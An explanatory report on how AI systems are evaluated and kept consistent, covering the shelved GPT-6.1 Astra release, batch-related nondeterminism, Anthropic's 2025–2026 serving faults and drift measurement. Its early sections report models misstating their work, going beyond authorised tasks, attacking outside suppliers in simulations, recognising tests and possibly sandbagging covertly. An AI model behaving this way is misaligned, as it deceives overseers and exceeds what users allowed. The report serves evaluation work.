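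A model that scores zero on one test for a behaviour may still show it in another. In separate simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software suppliers in up to 12% of runs when the instructions didn't make clear whether it was allowed to use the internet.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws partly on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying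 within scope and describing its work to users.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same update had made the model better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. A model that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles will be limits that someone set on purpose. For example, if the refund assistant found a way to pay without a manager's required approval, a test that measures only completed refunds would count that as a success. Jain told the Journal that balancing persistence with respect for limits remains difficult.

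The news reports show that OpenAI was willing to block a release, but not how it decides whether to release a model. They give no scores or thresholds and don't identify who made the decision. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI would look for the cause of the deception, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

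OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. A commentary on its system card (the developer's safety report), thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. But GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and OpenAI released it knowing about this regression. GPT-6.1 had also fallen short in honest reporting. Without its scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was much better or OpenAI accepted a similar weakness.

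SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, found another regression before the release. It received access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asked models for help in evading biological screening. With the external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the test. SecureBio received the updated versions on 6 November, 11 days before the release.

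### What the tests miss

Tests become less informative with use. The shop's developers may adjust the assistant's instructions until it passes every case in the suite, without making it better at similar requests. Testing it on cases the developers never see can reveal this. Attacks also become dated, and Zhou recommends adding new ones regularly.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, and the model seems four times as safe although its behaviour in real tasks hasn't changed. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test,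 is a related problem. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. The company acknowledges that models' awareness of tests limits what its evaluations can show. The shop can test with copies of real requests and order records, with personal details replaced, instead of inventing a "Test Customer" who orders "Product A".

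A suite also can't include tests for problems nobody has thought of. OpenAI had no test for goblins before its models began mentioning them. The shop can look for unexpected changes by running both versions on 10,000 past requests and having staff read every case where the decisions differ. If the versions agree on 98% of requests, staff have 200 to read, and none needs a label beforehand. Staff should also read some of the matching cases, because both versions may make the same mistake, or the new version may reach the same decision but explain it in a strange way.

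## How is a released system kept consistent?

Suppose the refund assistant refuses a late request on Monday and approves an identical one on Thursday. Someone may have retrained the model in between. But the model could also be unchanged, and the difference could come from random sampling, a rounding error, a faulty server or an edit to the system prompt, none of which retraining would fix.

The shop can start by sending the request twenty times on Thursday. If the assistant approves it eleven times and refuses it nine times, a single refusal on Monday and a single approval on Thursday are not evidence of a change. If it approves all twenty, and the shop's log records twenty refusals on Monday, something has changed in the weights, the inputs or the serving software.

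### Why identical requests get different answers

A model gives each candidate token a score z, and the serving software picks each token with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one of two candidates scores one point higher than the other, the software picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the candidate with the higher score. An operator who wants some variety can keep the temperature above zero and fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, so that a repeated run makes the same choices.

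Neither setting guarantees the same answer, because rounding can still change the scores. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the unpredictable finishing times of a graphics chip's many processors are not the main reason the order of addition varies, although engineers often assumed they were. When a language model generates text, the chip almost never adds numbers in the order in which its processors finish. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

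The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses its method of calculation based on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip adding four numbers, a, b, c and d. If this is the only sum in the batch, the chip splits it between two processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four such sums, each processor takes whole sums and adds the numbers in sequence. A refund request can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours, because the number of other requests affects the calculation, even though their content doesn't.

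### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

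One changed token can alter the rest of an answer because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of varying size. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched again.

A model's wording can change without changing its decision. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems for the Qwen model and 484 for the Llama model, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, or 2.5% and 1.2%. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points. Decisions on borderline refunds could change more often, because rounding matters only when two options are nearly tied.

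The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generating them was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some improvements.

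#### The fix in 2026

Operators of open models can now turn on deterministic inference, though it is off by default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for a similar program called vLLM, still labels the feature as beta and warns that it may slow the server down.

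The slowdown can affect requests that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues added one request that needed repeatable output to a server handling ten ordinary ones. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total output was about 415 tokens a second, compared with 931 when the eleventh request was also ordinary. They suggest that this slowdown is why engineers mostly use repeatable output for debugging and verification.

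Newer methods slow the system less. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, recalculate recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if any differ. They run this check only on requests that need it. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then add dummy entries during generation to keep the batch size constant. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels.

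Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but fix in advance the settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. Their system took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard serving, while the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.7 to 10 times as long. The largest differences come from overloaded servers with growing queues. In two tests at loads each system could sustain, the built-in modes took about twice as long as the new method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the use of batch-invariant kernels throughout the training and serving software of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. These kernels add negligible overhead to text generation, according to DeepSeek itself.

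All these guarantees apply only while the rest of the system stays the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the type of chip, the software versions, the number format and the division of work among chips were all fixed. A company that serves a model on several kinds of chip can't use these methods to guarantee identical text on all of them. Repeatable output also doesn't make a close decision stable. An assistant that is nearly undecided about late refunds will give identical requests the same answer, but that answer may still change when a customer adds a comma.

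#### When rounding affects learning

Rounding differences can also change what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another calculates the updates. If the two round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answers. Xin and colleagues tested this with a training recipe that other researchers had already found to be unstable. With standard software, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 in about 200 steps. When both programs did exactly the same arithmetic, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.84. Thinking Machines Lab also saw training collapse, but found that a statistical correction for the mismatch prevented it without exact agreement.

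### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Rounding causes small, random-looking changes in a system that is working as intended. Faults in the serving software can do more harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
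| Out-of-place characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By 2 September |
| The software sometimes dropped the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with room for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers unintentionally misdirected many more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others noticed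 nothing.

The second fault came from a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault was a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip), which Anthropic exposed while fixing another problem. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero because different parts of the calculation used different precision, so it added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug. The bug sometimes made a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens return completely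 wrong results. Whether this happened depended on the batch size, which operations had run before, and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released them to small groups first. It gives several reasons why it still missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations didn't show the problems that users were reporting. The evaluation results were also noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic reports the share of affected requests for only the routing fault, so outsiders can't compare how much harm the three faults did.

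### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A product can also get worse while the model and the servers stay the same. Users of Claude Code complained about its quality in the spring of 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API (its interface for other programs) were unaffected.

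On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The company states that it never intentionally degrades its models, but here it knowingly gave up some quality for speed.

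On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to save time and money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude lost its reasons for earlier edits, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

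On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. It had tested the instruction for weeks without finding a regression. Later, it removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how precise they were, so the drop could partly be due to chance, though its appearance in both models makes that less likely.

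Anthropic then changed its procedures so that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and every edit to the system prompt would go through a broad set of tests on each model. Changes that might reduce quality would reach users gradually, after a waiting period. The company also improved its automated code reviewer. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on the faulty code with enough context, Opus 4.7 found the bug that had deleted the reasoning, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

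### Measuring drift

In both incidents, Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. An operator can get a clearer signal by sending the same set of requests to each version of a system. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define the drift between two versions as

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a request and g is the kind of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to staff or authorising a payment. Drift, D, is the share of requests for which the kind of outcome changes. A change may be an improvement, and D does not count cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, since both are answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend checking correctness separately.

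D also includes chance variation, so the shop should run each version twice, as in tests before a release. Suppose the old version approves a particular request with probability p and the new version approves it with probability q. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs of the new version disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-version figures from the last one gives

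p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

The result is zero when the update hasn't changed any request's chance of approval, however random the decisions are. Suppose the two versions disagree on 8% of requests, while two runs of the old version disagree on 2% and two runs of the new one on 4%. The average disagreement between runs of the same version is 3%, so the excess is 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points. An update that completely reversed the decision on 50 of 1,000 requests could produce this excess.

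The shop should compare decisions instead of text. The Qwen model in Xin and colleagues' study changed its wording on 60% of problems when only the load changed, and that much variation would hide almost any effect of an update. The shop should also spread the runs over busy and quiet hours so that the same-version figures include the effect of load.

#### Was ChatGPT getting worse?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to drift by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost much of its ability.

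Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that the researchers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get none, though neither could recognise a prime number. GPT-4 had mostly switched from answering "prime" by default to answering "not prime". The researchers also counted code as a failure if it didn't run exactly as written. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running even when the code itself might have been correct.

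A revised version of the paper also tested numbers that weren't prime, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. GPT-4 had therefore become worse at this question in this wording, but a different prompt might still have brought out the old ability. Either way, companies whose software runs the model's output directly are at risk, because an otherwise harmless formatting change can stop the software from working.

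### What would have caught the faults?

#### Pinned versions

Model providers generally let customers pin a version, which means requesting it by name instead of always receiving the newest one. Pinning prevents the provider from replacing the weights without the customer's knowledge. It wouldn't have helped in August 2025, because the faults affected the servers that ran Sonnet 4 and other named versions. A customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 could still have had requests go to the wrong server.

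In 2026, a programmer who stayed on an older release of Claude Code might have avoided both the limit on reply length and the bug that cleared old reasoning. Anthropic delivered the fixes in numbered releases, which suggests that the faults were also tied to releases. But anyone who pinned a faulty release would have missed the fix. API customers were better protected because they wrote their own system prompts and chose their own settings.

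Pinning only postpones an update, because providers eventually retire old versions. After that, the shop can no longer run the old version for comparison. Before the retirement date, it should therefore run its test requests several times on the old version and save every decision, so that it can still tell real drift from chance. If the shop runs an open model on its own servers, nobody else can retire the model. But the shop will eventually have to replace its chips and serving software, and either change can alter the answers.

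#### Small first releases

A company can release a change to a small group of users first and compare them with everyone else. In March 2026, users complained soon after Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, so a small release would probably have revealed the problem before most users saw it. The system prompt instruction limiting reply length went out on the same day as Opus 4.7. If half of the new model's users had kept the old system prompt, Anthropic could have separated the instruction's effect from the model's.

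The group has to use the product for long enough to reach the fault. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a quick trial would have missed it. Anthropic's new waiting periods, which it calls soak periods, address this problem. A small first release would have helped less with the routing fault in August 2025, which began with under 1% of requests and became serious only after a separate change to the traffic.

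A gradual release also makes a system less consistent while it lasts. If the shop gives a new version to 5% of its customers, two people with identical orders may get different decisions. Zhou's method avoids this by recording the new version's decisions without acting on them.

#### Tests on the live system

Evaluations before release use whatever servers and settings the testers choose, while tests on the live system send known requests along the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic decided to run evaluations continuously on the live system to catch faults like the routing error.

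Average scores would have been a poor way to find that error. Suppose a correctly routed request succeeds 80% of the time and a misrouted one 60% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average success rate falls from 80% to 79.84%. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, Anthropic would need about a million test requests before the fault and another million after it. If 16% were misrouted, it would need about 2,600 each time. Testing the two kinds of server separately would take only about 80 requests to each.

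Narrow checks can catch other faults in the same way. A program that looks for Thai characters in answers to English questions could have caught the configuration error with very few examples, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. Testers would have had to vary the batch size to find the dropped tokens. To find the bug in Claude Code, they would have had to use the public version, leave a session for over an hour, then return and continue for several turns.

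#### Reports from users

Users noticed the problems in both incidents before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints rose in early August 2025, but the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. In 2026 it began investigating in early March but didn't correct the last fault until 20 April, partly because new faults kept appearing.

The content of complaints is more useful than their number. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and normally gets about 100 complaints, give or take about 10. If a fault spoils 80 answers and a quarter of those customers complain, the shop gets 20 extra complaints, an increase that could easily be chance. If all 20 mention the same foreign word in a reply, the shop can be almost certain that something is wrong. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults.

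#### Rollback

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, limits the damage from a fault once somebody has noticed it. Anthropic stopped the wrong-character fault on 2 September 2025, eight days after it began, by restoring earlier settings. It never reproduced the token-dropping bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. This was sensible, because engineers can restore a working version before they understand what went wrong. OpenAI also rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o.

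An operator can roll back quickly only if it has kept the old weights, system prompt and software together and in working order. Restoring just one of these might create a combination that nobody has tested. Rollback also doesn't reverse what the system did in the meantime. The shop would still have to find the refunds a faulty version paid and delete any incorrect notes it saved about customers.

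#### Change notices

A notice of when and how a system has changed helps users connect a problem with its cause. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside Claude Code, but most users still didn't change the setting. A notice about clearing old reasoning might have been more useful. Users could then have reported that Claude became forgetful after a break, giving engineers the detail they needed to reproduce the bug.

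Staff need such a record too. In August 2025, a single timeline of complaints and changes, including routine changes, would have shown that complaints rose suddenly on the same day as the traffic change. Anthropic has since created a public account and discussion threads to explain changes to developers. A useful notice from the shop's supplier would cover new default settings and serving software as well as new models.

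### What the precautions cost

Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's staff from freely reading users' conversations with Claude, especially those that users haven't sent as feedback. This protects users but made the faults of 2025 harder to find and reproduce. Engineers can test with invented requests instead, but these may not recreate the circumstances that cause a fault. The shop could also log each decision with the delivery date and software version, but without the customer's message. The log would show which payments fell outside the policy and which version made them, but often not why.

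More tests also mean more false alarms. If the shop runs 20 independent tests after every change, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a harmless change will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Lowering the chance to 0.25% per test reduces the overall rate to about 5%, but nearly doubles the number of requests each test needs to detect the same real drop. The shop can instead keep the more sensitive tests and, when one raises an alarm, repeat it with new requests before stopping a release.

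Waiting periods delay improvements as well as faults. If every change waits a week, customers wait an extra week for a correction to a wrong refund deadline. Exempting repairs from the wait would be risky, because Anthropic's token-dropping bug reached users through an attempted repair. Restoring a version that has worked well for months is safer than releasing a new fix, so the shop could allow immediate rollbacks but test every new fix. It might wait a day before releasing a change in the assistant's tone and two weeks before releasing one that affects payments.
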